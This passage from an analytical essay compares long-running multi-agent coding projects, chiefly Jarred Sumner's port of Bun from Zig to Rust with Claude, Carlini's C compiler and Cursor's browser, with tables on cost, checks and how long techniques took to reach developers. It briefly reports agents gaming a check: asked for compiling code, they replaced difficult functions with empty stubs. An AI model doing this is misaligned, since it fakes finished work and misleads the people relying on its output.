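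Carlini's project was probably not a case of a user getting more out of a released model. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and he described the two-week project on 5 February, so he must have started it in January. As an Anthropic employee, he presumably had early access.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he discloses that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. He wanted to move about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept recurring in Bun.

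Sumner used about 50 "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code over 11 days in May. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that starts many subagents and passes work between them. Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude recorded the rules in a guide. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and none of the reasoning behind it, because Sumner believed the agent that wrote the code would be biased towards accepting it.

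The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing each other's work. Sumner banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The first complete translation had about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents worked through in parallel.

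According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, Sumner wrote online on 5 May that there was a "very high chance" he would throw all the code out. He merged it nine days later, after the whole test suite of more than a million checks had passed on every platform. Bun's website puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. The new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has fixed.

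Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) examined his own copy and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a regular release. The outside evidence is stronger for the Bun port than for the browser, because Claude Code's users run the code every day.

The workflows were also new when Sumner merged the port. Anthropic announced them two weeks later, on 28 May, and the news site TestingCatalog cites the port as an example of their use. Sumner writes that without them he would have had to build his own harness. So the port shows what Anthropic could get from its next model and harness, which outsiders did not yet have.

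### OpenClaw and new uses

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread in early 2026, is harder to compare with a developer's product because its appeal doesn't depend on a test score. It connects a released model to a person's computer and messaging apps so they can send it errands in a chat. People use it for things they would not have opened a coding agent to do, even though the model is no better at any one task than it was before.

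Outside gain can't measure a new use like this, because the developer has no score to compare with. But a new use can matter as much as a higher score, especially for safety. An agent with lasting access to someone's messages and files can do damage that a test in a sealed container would not reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI could have built such an assistant. One plausible reason they didn't do it first is that a large company has more to lose if it goes wrong.

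### What these projects are worth as evidence

| Project | Model | Agents at once | Time | Reported cost | Main check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Several | Hundreds | Close to a week | Trillions of tokens, no price | Not reported |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiler test suites, building Linux |
| Bun port | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | Up to 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | Bun's existing test suite |

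The Bun port used about 79 billion tokens. Most were stored text that the system reread at a discount, so the average price was about $2 per million tokens. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost about $2 million. Cursor used other models and may have paid much less per token, but its experiments probably cost far more than Anthropic's two.

None of the three projects included a matched comparison, so we can't tell how much of their results came from the harness rather than the model or the spending. The controlled results on MLE-bench are a reason to doubt that extra agents added much. But the MLE-bench agents worked on a single prediction problem, while a compiler or a translation has thousands of parts that different agents can work on separately.

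The builders also chose which projects to show. Dex is unusual in reporting failed attempts, and companies that want to sell agents have little reason to publish theirs.

These agents also had more human help than the word "autonomous" suggests. Huntley watched the output for bad habits, Carlini kept improving the tests, and Sumner monitored his workflows for most of the 11 days. The two Anthropic projects relied on good existing tests. The browser had no comparable published check and has the weakest evidence of quality. This fits AISI's finding that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

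### How long the techniques stayed outside

| Technique | Outside version | Developer's version | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one agent going until the work is done | Huntley, July 2025 | Anthropic's plugin, December 2025 | About 5 months |
| Keep one agent going until the work is done | Huntley, July 2025 | OpenAI's /goal, April 2026 | About 9 months |
| Many agents with separate roles | Cursor, January 2026 | Anthropic's dynamic workflows, May 2026 | About 4 months |

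The intervals for the loop are the more reliable ones, because Anthropic named its plugin after Ralph and OpenAI's command does much the same thing. Anthropic released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 after Huntley's post but before the plugin. Anyone who tested those models only in sessions that stopped early could have underestimated them on long projects. The effect on shorter tasks was probably small, since METR found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

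The third interval may not measure borrowing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had probably been working on the idea before Cursor published. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compared Cursor's arrangement to the way Claude Code already used subagents. A press report, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both released multi-agent tools in the week of Carlini's post, less than a month after Cursor's.

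Newer models and harnesses have reduced the need for the loop. Najt (2026) wrote in March that the shell script was no longer really necessary because agent harnesses had become good at continuing until the task was done. Lin's comparison of GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.5 also suggests that persistence depends partly on the model. But a month before Najt's post, Carlini still needed a loop for Opus 4.6 because Claude Code would otherwise stop and wait.

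The practice of starting agents with a fresh context has lasted longer. Cursor's agents still needed occasional fresh starts to stay on task, and each of Sumner's reviewers began with an empty context. Claude Code's workflows can now do this without a shell script by starting each subagent separately with only the material it needs.
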